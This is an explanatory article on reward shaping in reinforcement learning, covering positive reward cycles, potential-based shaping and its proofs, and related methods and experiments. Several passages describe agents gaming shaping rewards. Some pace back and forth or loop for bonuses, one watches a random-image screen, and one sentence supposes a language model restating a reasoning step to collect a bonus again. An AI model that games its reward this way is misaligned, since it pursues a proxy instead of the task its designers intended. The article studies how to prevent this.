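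The rewards might be harmless if trainers withdrew them once the dog had learned the task. In a second experiment, 37 people each trained a single dog, which Ho and colleagues had programmed to improve regardless of the feedback it got. After two days of perfect behaviour, the dog walked the six-move cycle. The average total reward for the cycle was +0.67, smaller than before but still positive. In a longer version with 41 people and seven perfect days, the total fell to +0.19, not significantly different from zero. Participants still rewarded the correct steps along the path, though less than at first. People do reduce rewards as a learner improves, as Skinner did with his dog, but in these experiments they did so slowly. A reinforcement-learning agent could have found the cycle long before the rewards became too small to make repeating it worthwhile.

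### Making repetition unprofitable

**Equal penalties.** Randløv and Alstrøm did not punish the bicycle for moving away, so an obvious fix is to subtract as much for moving away as the agent earns for moving closer. In Klassen's chain, a move back would then give −4 and a round trip −2, so pacing would earn less than walking to the goal at any discount factor. In general, according to Parr, the shaping rewards around every possible cycle in an undiscounted task must add up to zero.

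An agent can still profit from a loop even if each move cancels its reverse. Suppose a one-way door leads from the cell next to the goal back to the start, and the designer treats going through it as a single move away. The agent earns 8 from four moves forward and loses 4 at the door, so it gains 4 per lap. The penalty has to reflect all the progress that the agent loses by going through the door. Discounting leaves a smaller gain, because the agent receives the bonus before the penalty. At a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 3 followed by a penalty of 3 is worth 0.03. A larger penalty could remove both gains, but it would also discourage necessary detours. Potential-based shaping removes both without discouraging those detours.

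Knox and Stone kept the rewards the same but had the goal send the agent back to the start, where it could earn more, instead of ending the episode. With this change, an agent in Klassen's chain would earn an average of 22 per move by repeatedly walking to the goal, compared with 0.5 by pacing. When 107 people trained agents on this version of the grid task, success no longer fell as the discount factor rose from 0 to 0.99. Far-sighted agents also learned more about the goal itself. After Knox and Stone blocked the best route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained agents with a discount factor of 0.99 found another route to it, while none with a discount factor below 0.9 did.

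This change helps only if repeated trips to the goal earn more per move than the cycle. A robot that vibrates against a ball might still keep vibrating. The learning algorithm matters too. Knox and Stone's agent recalculated the value of every cell about 40 times per move, which is impossible in large tasks. A version that mostly updated the values of nearby cells took an average of 272 moves to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for the original. They think the modified agent kept returning to familiar cells because those already had positive values, while distant cells still had a value of zero.

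If each cell of the chain gives its bonus only on the first visit, the bonuses total at most 15, and pacing soon earns only the −1 penalty for each move. But the agent's state must include which bonuses it has already collected. Otherwise, the same move from the same cell sometimes earns 2 and sometimes −1, and the agent has no way to distinguish the two cases.

One-time bonuses can also lead to detours. Suppose every new cell earns a bonus of 3, including four cells in a dead end next to the start. Exploring the dead end and coming back takes eight moves and earns a net 4 before discounting. The agent should make this detour before going to the goal if the discount factor is 0.999, but not if it is 0.99, because the delay would then reduce its return by about 8. The designer must also decide what counts as the same achievement. For example, a language model could restate a rewarded step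 of reasoning in new words to collect the bonus again.

**Caps and a deduction for success.** *ELLA* (Mirchandani, Karamcheti and Sadigh, 2021) combines a once-only bonus with two further safeguards. It trains an agent to follow instructions such as "put the red ball next to the blue box" and gives the agent a bonus λ for completing simpler ones such as "go to the red ball". One classifier detects when the agent has completed a simple instruction, and another learns from successful episodes which simple instructions are relevant. Each simple instruction can earn the bonus only once per episode, a limit introduced specifically to prevent cycles like the one in the bicycle example.

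When the agent succeeds, ELLA subtracts all its bonuses from the final reward. It increases each deduction to make up for the discounting between the bonus and the end of the episode. With λ at 1 and γ at 0.99, bonuses on moves 10 and 20 of a 30-move episode lead to a deduction of about 2.33. Every successful episode therefore has the same return as it would without shaping, so the agent gains nothing by collecting extra bonuses before it succeeds.

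Unsuccessful episodes keep their bonuses, because the agent would otherwise get no net reward for partial progress. This means that the deduction does not remove a positive cycle by itself. In Klassen's chain with γ at 0.999, it would reduce the value of walking to the goal from 110 to about 95 and leave pacing at 501. ELLA also needs to keep the bonuses small enough that failing can never be better than succeeding:

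λ < γᴴ r_H / n

Here H is the maximum length of an episode, r_H is the task reward for succeeding on the last move, and n is the number of simple instructions. In one test task, H was 128 and n was 36. An immediate success earned almost 20, but a success on the last move earned only 2. With a discount factor of 0.99, λ would have to be below about 0.015, which may be too small to guide the agent. A designer who knew that a good agent needed at most 20 moves, and that no episode offered more than five of the simple instructions, could raise the limit on λ to about 2.8, but the guarantee would then depend on both facts being true.

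Mirchandani and colleagues compared ELLA with ordinary PPO on six grid-world tasks, training each method three times per task. ELLA learned faster on four of them. It made no difference on one where the simple instructions were about as hard to complete as the task, and helped only slightly on one with over 1.5 million possible instructions. These comparisons show that capped bonuses can still speed up learning, but they don't measure how often the agent would have collected the same bonuses repeatedly without the cap. The method also needs a lot of data, since the classifier that detects completed instructions used 15,000 pairs of positive and negative examples for each type of simple task.

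**Bonuses that shrink.** The designer can also let the agent collect bonuses repeatedly but reduce them over time. Forbes and colleagues describe PIES, a method by Behboudian and colleagues that lowers the weight of the shaping term during training until it reaches zero. The agent then trains on the task reward alone, so the cycle no longer has any value. But the designer has to choose how quickly to lower the weight. If it falls too fast, the agent loses its guidance before it can reach the goal. If it falls too slowly, the agent may spend most of its training on the cycle and then have to look for the goal without help.

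Some bonuses are meant to shrink on their own. For example, an agent may earn a bonus for reaching situations it cannot yet predict, and the bonus normally fades as those situations become familiar. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which such an agent was placed in a maze with a screen that showed random images. The agent could never learn to predict the next image, so the bonus never faded and the agent stayed to watch the screen.

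## Shaping by differences in potential

A designer can reward progress without rewarding repetition by making the agent pay back each bonus when it loses the progress that earned it. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this idea into a general formula. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, which is usually an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. For every move from a state s to a state s', the agent then receives the task reward plus

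F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding this term leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, a property known as *policy invariance*. The designer may choose any potentials, even misleading ones, but γ must be the agent's discount factor.

In Klassen's chain, each move has a reward of −1 before shaping. Let γ be 1, and let the potential rise by 3 per cell, from 0 at the start to 15 at the goal. Shaping adds 3 to a move forward and subtracts 3 from a move back, so the two moves give 2 and −4. The round trip totals −2, the same as without shaping. Shaping also leaves the total unchanged for a lap through the one-way door from the cell next to the goal back to the start, even if the designer doesn't know the door exists. Going through the door lowers the potential from 12 to 0, so that move gives −13. A lap of four moves forward and one through the door therefore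 totals 8 − 13 = −5, or −1 for each of its five moves.

The factor γ removes the small net gain that discounting leaves when bonuses and penalties are equal. With γ at 0.99, the first move forward earns a bonus of 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. Moving back on the next step brings a penalty of 3, which is also 2.97 after discounting.

### Two proofs

One proof adds up the shaping term over a run. For three moves through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted total is

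[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The agent gains γΦ(s₁) when it enters s₁ and loses the same amount when it leaves, and s₂ cancels in the same way. This is a telescoping sum, so only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains after T moves. In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as T grows, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The shaping term therefore changes every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

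The other proof uses the Bellman equation, which links the value of an action to the values of the actions available one step later. In the original task, the optimal values satisfy

Q*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s') + γ max Q*(s', a')]

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action a'. Now subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s') inside the brackets and take it away again:

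Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max(Q*(s', a') − Φ(s'))]

This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task, so that task's optimal values are the original values Q*(s, a) minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a state, so subtracting it doesn't change which action is best.

Klassen points out that the same shift applies to the values of every policy. A policy that falls 0.05 short of the best return in the shaped task also falls 0.05 short in the original one. This matters because training rarely produces an exactly optimal policy.

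*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that a cycle can earn shaping reward, although people sometimes summarise the theorem by saying that it earns none. Suppose the start of the corridor has a potential of −15, the goal has a potential of 0 and γ is 0.99. A robot that keeps walking into the wall at the start earns a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−15) + 15 = 0.15 on every move, for a discounted total of 15 if it never stops. A robot that walks to the goal also earns a discounted total of 15, so walking into the wall has no advantage.

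The result predates its use in reinforcement learning. In *Bounds and Transformations for Discounted Finite Markov Decision Chains* (1975), Porteus studied ways to convert a decision process into an equivalent one that may be easier to solve. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Ng, Harada and Russell proved one of Porteus's results again and added a partial converse.

### What the converse rules out

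Conversely, for any shaping term that is not a difference in potential, there is some task in which adding it makes a suboptimal policy optimal. Differences in potential are therefore the only terms a designer can safely add without knowing anything about the task reward or where actions lead.

Suppose two routes of the same length connect the same two states. A shaping term that is a difference in potential adds the same total on both routes, because the total depends only on the endpoints and the number of moves. A term without this form might add 1 more on the left route than on the right. If the task reward is 0.5 higher on the right, the shaped reward then favours the left route, even though it earns less task reward. With such a term, the designer can rule out this error only by knowing something about the routes or the task reward.

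Under the converse, a term that is not a difference in potential can still work in a given task. The corridor's bonus of 0.1 for each move to the right is one such term, and the best policy with it still goes to the goal.

Even a small change to the formula can break the guarantee. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of Φ(s') − Φ(s). Leaving out γ adds (1 − γ)Φ(s') to each move, a small reward for being in a state with high potential. Grześ shows that a designer who departs from the formula has to fit the shaping term to the task's transition probabilities.

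*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that potential-based shaping remains the only safe additive form even when the designer has certain kinds of partial knowledge about those probabilities. For a fully specified task, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes all the reward transformations that preserve the optimal policies. These include more than potential-based shaping, but designers usually lack the knowledge to use the others.

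### Choosing the potential

Any potential leaves the best policy unchanged, but some make it much easier to find. According to Klassen's slides, the ideal potential is the optimal value function V*, because every state in the shaped task then has an optimal value of 0. For example, V* can serve as the potential in the original corridor, with γ at 0.9 and a task reward of 1 at the goal. The goal has a potential of 0 because the episode ends there.

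| Cell | Potential V* | Shaped reward for going right | Shaped reward for going left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 0 | −0.07 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.14 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0 | −0.15 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.19 |

The robot can now choose correctly in every cell by comparing the immediate rewards. Each number in the last column is the advantage of going left. But the designer would have to know the optimal values in advance, as with Laud's opportunity value.

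Ng, Harada and Russell therefore tested rough estimates of V*. In their first experiment, an agent crossed a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move gave a reward of −1, without discounting. Moves succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. Since an agent heading for the goal gets about 0.8 cells closer per move, they set each cell's potential to minus its distance from the goal divided by 0.8, so a cell 20 cells away had a potential of −25. They also tried half this potential, which underestimates the number of moves left from every cell, and compared both with no shaping.

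In their second experiment, the agent had to pick up four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state included which flags the agent already had. For an agent that had completed n of the five subgoals, the potential was

Φ(s) = −(5 − n − 0.5)/5 × t

where t was an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the final goal. If t is 100, the potential starts at −90 and rises by 20 with each flag. This is a way to reward subgoals that an agent cannot exploit by repeating them, because any move that undid a subgoal would also take back its 20 points. Ng, Harada and Russell tested a more finely tuned estimate as well.

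Forbes and colleagues report that shaping helped the agent learn to visit the series of goals faster. Klassen concludes from the experiments that potentials can help designers find useful shaping terms in practice. But a simple formula for distance was close to the true value function in these grids, and a designer may have no comparable estimate for a more complicated task.

### The same effect from better initial values

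An agent that learns with Q-learning can get the same benefit without any shaping term. Q-learning keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every state and action. After each move, it shifts the estimate towards the reward r it received plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α sets the size of the shift. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compared two such learners. One receives the shaping term and starts with estimates of 0. The other receives only the task reward but starts with Φ(s) as its estimate for every action in state s. Wiewiora proved that if both learners go through the same moves, their estimates always change by the same amounts.

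Suppose cells 2 and 3 of the corridor have potentials of 0.2 and 0.3, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.5. The robot moves right from cell 2 to cell 3 and earns no task reward. The learner with shaping receives 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.07, so its estimate rises from 0 to 0.035. The learner without shaping receives no reward, and its estimates for cells 2 and 3 start at 0.2 and 0.3. Its estimate for cell 2 moves halfway from 0.2 to 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, reaching 0.235, which is also a rise of 0.035.

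The proof extends this to every later move by induction. As long as the two tables differ by exactly Φ(s), the learner without shaping has a discounted estimate for the next state that is γΦ(s') higher and an estimate for the current action that is Φ(s) higher. The difference between these amounts, γΦ(s') − Φ(s), is the shaping term that the other learner receives, so both make the same update and the tables still differ by Φ(s). Because this gap is the same for every action in a state, the two learners also behave identically if they choose actions by comparing estimates within a state, as most common methods do.

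In this setting, potential-based shaping works as an initial guess about which states are good, and the agent corrects it through experience. A good guess saves the agent some exploration, though a bad one can slow learning. When the agent can store a separate value for every state, Wiewiora recommends setting the initial values directly instead. The shaping term may still help an agent with a more limited representation, because the potential can be any function of the state. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks or to arbitrary learning rules.

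Some training methods cannot benefit from the shaping term. GRPO is one of them when it uses only each answer's total reward, γ is 1, and the potential is 0 at the end of every answer. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so under these conditions the shaping term adds the same amount to every total. GRPO then removes that amount when it subtracts the group average.

### Where an episode ends

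The telescoping proof assumed that the task never ends, so the last potential fades to zero. An episode of N moves leaves a remainder of γᴺΦ(s_N), which the agent can influence by choosing where to finish. Grześ gives an example with two goals. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a neighbouring state with a potential of 0, the shaped reward is 1,000γ for entering the worthless goal and 100 + 10γ for entering the valuable one. The worthless goal therefore gives the larger shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

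Grześ fixes this by setting the potential to 0 in whatever state the episode ends. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving out the shaping term on the final move. This does not work because it leaves γᴺ⁻¹Φ(s_{N−1}) in the total, and the agent can also choose its second-to-last state.

In Klassen's chain with potentials from 0 to 15, changing the goal's potential to 0 turns the bonus of 3 on the last move into a loss of 12, which cancels the 12 the robot earned on its first four moves. If the designer instead subtracts 15 from every potential, the potentials run from −15 at the start to 0 at the goal, and the last move earns 3 again. The two versions rank policies the same way. With no discounting, the goal could keep its potential of 15, because every completed run ends there and receives the same extra amount.

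The rule also applies when a time limit stops the episode. The potential of the cell where the robot stops then counts as 0, but the cell keeps its usual potential whenever the robot passes through it. With potentials from −15 to 0, a robot that is still in cell 0 at the time limit receives 15 from the shaping term on its last move. A robot that walks to the goal also receives 15 from the shaping term in total. Without the reward at the time limit, the shaping term would give more for some endings than for others, and the task reward alone would no longer determine which behaviour is best.

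### Potentials that depend on actions or time

A designer may want to recommend an action, such as going right in cell 3, as well as rate the states. In 2003, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan extended the method to potentials that depend on both the state and the action. The shaping term becomes γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a), where a' is the agent's next action. The optimal value of each action then falls by Φ(s, a), which can differ between the actions in a state. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains that the agent must therefore add Φ(s, a) back to its estimates before it picks the best action.

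The correction is easy to overlook, and leaving it out can reverse the advice. In cell 3 of the original corridor, moving right has a value of 0.9 and moving left has a value of 0.73. Suppose the designer recommends moving right by giving right a potential of 0.5 and left a potential of 0. The shaped values are then 0.4 for right and 0.73 for left, so an agent that compares them directly goes left. An agent that first adds the potentials back compares 0.9 with 0.73 and goes right.

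Potentials can also change during training, for example because a program improves its estimate of V* as the agent gains experience. Researchers had thought that the potentials must settle before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, proved otherwise for the form

F(s, t, s', t') = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

where t and t' are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s'. The agent must pay back the potential that a state had on arrival, even if it has changed by the time the agent leaves. The terms then cancel as before, leaving only the potential of the starting state. If the agent entered a cell with a potential of 5 and paid back a newly calculated potential of 2 when leaving, it would keep a profit of 3.

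To test this, Devlin and Kudenko gave a Q-learning agent potentials that never stopped changing. The agent had to find its way through a maze whose shortest route took 41 steps, with a reward of −1 per step and 100 at the goal. In one version, each cell received a new random potential between 0 and 50 whenever the agent entered it. In another, the potential was a random number between 0 and the distance to the goal, which tended to draw the agent away from the goal. They ran each version 100 times, with 1,000 episodes per run. The agents still learned the 41-step route, though more slowly than without shaping. No choice of initial values can reproduce this kind of shaping, because the later changes are unknown at the start.

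The guarantee is weaker when several agents learn together. Devlin and Kudenko had proved that potential-based shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, the combinations of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own. But a game can have several equilibria, and shaping can change which one the agents reach. In the 2012 experiments, two agents could earn 10 by coordinating, 5 by playing safe, or −10 if they tried to coordinate and failed. Without shaping, they learned to coordinate less than 10% of the time. Random potentials raised this share by changing how the agents explored. The agents never settled on the losing combination, even when the potentials favoured it. But the change in exploration could also lead a team to a worse equilibrium than it would have reached without shaping.

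### Turning advice into potentials

A designer often finds it easier to reward good actions than to write down a potential. Harutyunyan and colleagues tried to bridge this gap in 2015 with a method that learns a potential from any advice reward R_advice while the agent trains. The method treats −R_advice as a reward and learns its value function, which it uses as the potential. Once this function is accurate, on average

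Φ(s, a) = −R_advice(s, a) + γΦ(s', a')

Rearranging shows that the shaping term γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) equals the advice reward the designer wanted to give. Harutyunyan and colleagues believed that if the potential started at 0, the agent would not need to add it back to its estimates.

Behboudian and colleagues proved this belief wrong. When the potential is accurate, the agent in effect trains on the task reward plus the advice, and adding arbitrary advice can change the best policy. According to Forbes and colleagues, the guarantee holds only for the first action of a run, and later actions may be worse than optimal.

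The original experiments had not tested bad advice, so they did not reveal the flaw. In one, an agent had to reach the opposite corner of a 20-by-20 grid and received advice to go right or down. When Behboudian and colleagues repeated this experiment 50 times, the agent with advice again learned faster than one without it. They then corrected the method so that it preserved the best policy, but the corrected version no longer learned faster, even with good advice. They therefore proposed PIES. To guarantee that the best policy is preserved, PIES gradually removes the advice instead of putting it into potential-based form.

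### Exploration bonuses

Curiosity bonuses depend on what the agent has seen before, so a designer cannot write them as differences between fixed potentials of states. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) introduced potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), a method for converting such bonuses into a potential-based form. PBIM gives the agent the bonuses as usual until the last move of the episode and then subtracts them all, with an adjustment for discounting. Forbes and colleagues later generalised the method.

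ELLA makes the same deduction only after successful episodes. PBIM makes it after every episode, so an agent that collects bonuses until the episode times out gains nothing from them.

The bonuses still guide the agent because Forbes and colleagues deliberately put the deduction far from the actions that cause it. The agent first pursues the bonuses and only later learns that they add nothing to its return. This is the reverse of Laud's advice to shorten the reward horizon. However, the large negative reward at the end can temporarily teach the agent that states late in an episode are bad, and in many exploration tasks those are the states it most needs to reach. A second version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average bonus from each bonus, which makes the expected bonus and the expected deduction both zero.

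The more general method, generalized reward matching (GRM), lets the designer choose when to deduct each bonus, as long as each is deducted exactly once and not before the agent receives it. Deducting a bonus immediately is allowed but cancels it, so a designer could instead wait ten moves, or until the end of the episode if that comes sooner. Forbes and colleagues proved that GRM can reproduce every potential-based term that preserves the optimal policies. In two small test environments, PBIM and GRM prevented the agent from settling on a worse policy, and in some cases they also sped up training.

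Both methods require that a bonus not depend on the agent's later actions. Most curiosity bonuses meet this condition. Rewards for *empowerment*, which measure how much influence the agent's actions have over future states, generally do not, because they depend partly on what the agent will do next.

Bahrpeyma describes two newer results that relax other conditions. ADOPS, a 2025 method, uses the agent's value estimates to adjust each bonus so that a worse action never looks better than an optimal one. It also works in endless tasks, but its guarantee assumes that training settles on a stable policy. On Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that is hard to explore, ADOPS kept the benefit of exploration bonuses, while earlier potential-based corrections did no better than using no bonus. Lidayan and colleagues (2025) define the potential over the agent's entire history. If this potential has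 an upper limit and only rises during training, the learned policy eventually gets arbitrarily close to optimal, because the remaining increases become too small to matter.

### Stored experience and changing potentials

These theorems describe which policies are best, but most do not cover what happens when a neural network learns from the rewards. For example, some algorithms store past moves in a *replay buffer* and train on them repeatedly, and the potentials may change after the agent stores a move. Bahrpeyma warns that updating Φ(s') but keeping the old value of Φ(s) breaks the cancellation, so the guarantee no longer applies.

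The program can avoid this by recalculating both potentials with the current function. Each version of the reward then has the correct form and the same best policies. But the network has to learn new values whenever the potentials change, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem does not establish how well it will adapt.

When the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates or the contents of its replay buffer, two visits to the same state can earn different shaping rewards because the estimates or the buffer, which are not part of the state, have changed. Bahrpeyma argues that any guarantee then holds only for a larger decision process whose state includes the estimates and the buffer's contents. Such a guarantee does not ensure that the best policies of the original task stay the same.

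## Where learning fails although the best policy is unchanged

Policy invariance concerns the discounted total reward of a whole episode, but a learner mostly updates its policy from single steps or short sums of rewards. It uses value estimates for the remaining reward, and these are wrong early in training. Two reward functions with the same best policy can therefore lead to very different training runs, some of which never reach the goal.

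*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) measured this gap in MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agent starts in one corner of a 9 by 9 grid and must reach the opposite corner. In SimpleCrossing, a wall with one opening lies across the grid. In LavaCrossing, the barrier is a line of lava, and stepping into it ends the episode. The barrier's position changes from episode to episode. The agent has no memory and sees only the 7 by 7 or 5 by 5 cells around it. Reaching the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × steps/324, everything else earns 0, and an episode stops after 324 steps. The discount factor γ is 0.99.

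Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared two potentials. The straight-line potential is Φ = −d/D, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal and D is its value at the start. The shortest-path potential is Φ = −b/B, where b is the number of moves to the goal around walls and lava, and B is its value at the start. Both potentials are −1 at the start and 0 at the goal.

### One step at a time

The shaping term for a single step has two parts:

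γΦ(s') − Φ(s) = [Φ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ − 1)Φ(s')

The part in brackets rewards progress. The other part remains even when the agent makes no progress, and it is positive when the potential is negative. An agent that turns on the spot in the starting cell therefore earns 0.01 per step, or 3.24 over 324 steps. An agent that reaches the goal in 20 steps earns 1 for progress, about 0.1 from the second part and 0.94 from the task, or about 2.04 in total. Turning on the spot earns more without discounting, but the best policy still goes to the goal because its discounted return is 1.78, compared with 0.96 for turning on the spot. An agent that responds to the undiscounted sum may learn to turn on the spot instead.

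The second effect comes from the rule that the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. A step from s into any terminal state, even lava, earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative. Halfway to the goal, the straight-line potential gives 0.5 for stepping into lava and at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal. Reaching the goal still gives a higher return over the whole episode, because every episode that ends in lava or at the goal has a discounted shaping total of exactly 1, and only the goal adds a task reward. But an agent that steps into lava receives the rest of that shaping total immediately.

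Longer sums reduce these effects without removing them. PPO usually calculates advantages with *generalised advantage estimation*, which adds up r + γV(s') − V(s) over the following steps and multiplies the weight by γλ at each step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set λ to 0.95. If the critic, the network that estimates V, still outputs 0 everywhere, shaping contributes the following amount to the advantage of an action in state s₀:

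−Φ(s₀) + γ(1 − λ)[Φ(s₁) + γλΦ(s₂) + (γλ)²Φ(s₃) + …]

If λ were 1, the later potentials would cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), as in the telescoping proof. At λ = 0.95, they have a combined weight of 0.83, most of it on the next 20 steps. Shaping therefore guides the untrained agent towards actions that soon lead to high potentials. But on this grid the lava and the goal both have the highest potential, 0, so shaping can also guide the agent into the lava.

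Both the guidance and the distraction fade as the critic learns. In the shaped task, the correct value of a state is V(s) − Φ(s). With that estimate, the quantity that PPO adds up becomes

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ[V(s') − Φ(s')] − [V(s) − Φ(s)] = r + γV(s') − V(s)

The potentials cancel, and the agent makes the same updates as it would without shaping. Khabibullaev and Dandekar note that this equivalence is only approximate in their experiments, because their program rescales rewards during training. Their critic also has to estimate a potential that depends on the agent's position on the map, but its input covers only the small area in view.

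### What happened in 160 training runs

Khabibullaev and Dandekar preregistered the conditions, measures and tests of each experiment. They trained 10 agents per condition for three million steps each, all with the same PPO settings. The table shows the success rate averaged over all of training, which is higher for agents that learn sooner.

| Task and view | Task reward only | Straight-line potential | Shortest-path potential | One-sided bonus |
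|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaCrossing, 7 by 7 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.00 |
| LavaCrossing, 5 by 5 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.79 | Not tested |
| SimpleCrossing, 7 by 7 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.00 |
| SimpleCrossing, 5 by 5 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.65 | Not tested |

On LavaCrossing, the shortest-path potential beat the task reward alone with both views, though the result was borderline for the wider view (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons) and clearer for the narrower one (p = 0.007). Without shaping, agents soon learned to avoid the lava but often failed to find the opening. In a sample of five runs, 88% of the episodes that timed out ended before the agent had crossed the line of lava. The shortest-path potential rises along the route through the opening, while the straight-line potential can rise towards the lava. On SimpleCrossing with the wider view, agents did so well without shaping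 that shaping could improve little. With the narrower view, the straight-line potential slowed learning (p = 0.002).

The one-sided bonus used the same straight-line distance but rewarded progress without penalizing retreat. None of its 20 runs learned either task. The bonus creates a positive reward cycle, in which an agent that steps forward, turns round, steps back and turns round again earns up to 0.118 every six actions. Repeating this forever gives a return of about 2.0, similar to the return for reaching the goal. The bonus may therefore have changed the best policy, which the potential form prevents.

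Agents died more often with potential-based shaping than without it. Over the first 500,000 steps with the wider view, 22.5% of episodes ended in lava without shaping, 28.9% with the shortest-path potential and 53.3% with the straight-line potential. With the narrower view, the figures were 18.7%, 43.0% and 58.2%. Both potentials reward a step into lava, but the straight-line potential also tends to draw the agent towards it, which probably explains why deaths increased more with that potential.

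Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 in cells next to lava. Agents learned no faster, and 56.3% of early episodes ended in lava. The formula suggests that this is because the agent loses about 0.118 when it moves next to the lava but gets it back if it steps in. The opening is also next to lava, so the change discourages the agent from using the only way through.

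### Runs that went round in loops

The shortest-path potential had a low average on SimpleCrossing with the narrower view because three of the 10 runs never learned, while the other seven scored between 0.94 and 1.00. In almost every episode of those three runs, the agent went round in loops until time ran out. The agent earned 2.51 to 2.77 before discounting in episodes that timed out, compared with 2.11 to 2.14 in episodes that reached the goal. The (γ − 1)Φ term would produce this pattern.

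To test that explanation, Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential everywhere except in terminal states. The potential then ranged from 0 at the start to almost 1 next to the goal, and the (γ − 1)Φ term became a small penalty. Two of 10 new runs still never learned, and looping was no less common, so the term cannot be the only cause. The change also made the goal less attractive at first. With a shortest path of 12 moves, the final step has a shaping reward of about −0.92, which almost cancels a task reward of 0.94. They suggest that the critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from such a narrow view, or that reward rescaling may be the cause, but they tested neither idea.

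They designed this last test after seeing the loops, and treat its results and the death rates as exploratory. Their registered test of view size found no clear sign that shaping helps more when the agent sees less. They used one set of PPO settings and two small tasks. The shortest-path potential contains information about parts of the map the agent cannot see, so the experiments do not show how much of its advantage comes from that information and how much from the form of the reward.

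### Getting closer without getting there

A distance-based reward can trap an agent more severely if it is not potential-based. In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) gave agents a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and otherwise a penalty equal to their final distance from it. The best place to finish is still the goal. But in a maze, PPO agents settled in a corridor at the top and did not reach the goal in any of five runs. To do better, they would first have had to finish further away, and every small change in that direction lowered their reward. The same thing happened to a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze.

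This failure can also occur without walls. In another task, the agent moved around a 13 by 13 grid of pixels, all switched off at first, and had to switch some on to match a target picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. The agent could complete the picture without ever increasing this distance, yet PPO made no progress. If the target had 10 lit pixels, for example, a random first switch would be wrong 94% of the time. The agent learned to stop switching pixels before it could learn which ones to switch. In a similar Minecraft building task, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

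Trott and colleagues' remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the agent twice from the same start towards the same goal. Each run treats the other's final position as a place to avoid, and an unsuccessful run that ends at s gets

min(0, −d(s, g) + d(s, ḡ))

where g is the goal and ḡ is where the other run ended. If both runs end in the same dead end, they get the full penalty for distance. A run that ends elsewhere gets a smaller one. The algorithm also leaves the run that ended closer to the goal out of training, unless it succeeded or the two ended within a set distance of each other. With this method, PPO found the goal in all five runs in each maze. In the longest U-shaped mazes, however, success depended on a careful choice of the set distance.

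Trott and colleagues mostly gave the distance reward at the end of the episode, so their failures could come from the distance measure or from how they gave the reward. Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the potential-based form fixed and changed only the distance measure, and the straight-line version trapped fewer agents. On LavaCrossing with the wider view, three of 10 runs never learned, compared with one of 10 without shaping. They also cite a drone experiment by Zhang and colleagues, which again didn't use the exact potential-based form. Switching from straight-line to shortest-path distance in that experiment raised the success rate at 9 metres per second from 0% to 43.75%.

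### Adding a constant to the potential

The shift that Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried on the looping agents can speed up learning in other settings, because it changes the reward for each step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the best shift for Q-learning. When every estimate starts at Q₀, the first update to an action raises its estimate only if the shaped reward is above (1 − γ)Q₀. Shaping therefore guides the agent best when the shaped reward is above this threshold for moves to a higher potential and below it for all other moves.

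Suppose an ordinary step earns a reward of r and the agent's initial value estimates are Q₀. Müller and Kudenko calculate b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r and add b/(γ − 1) to every potential except those of terminal states. This shift adds b to the reward for every step that does not end the episode. By Wiewiora's equivalence, it has the same effect as changing the initial estimates, which are hard to set in a neural network. In a grid world with a reward only at the goal, they tried initial estimates of −1, 0 and 1. In each case, only the matching shift led to the best policy within 250,000 steps.

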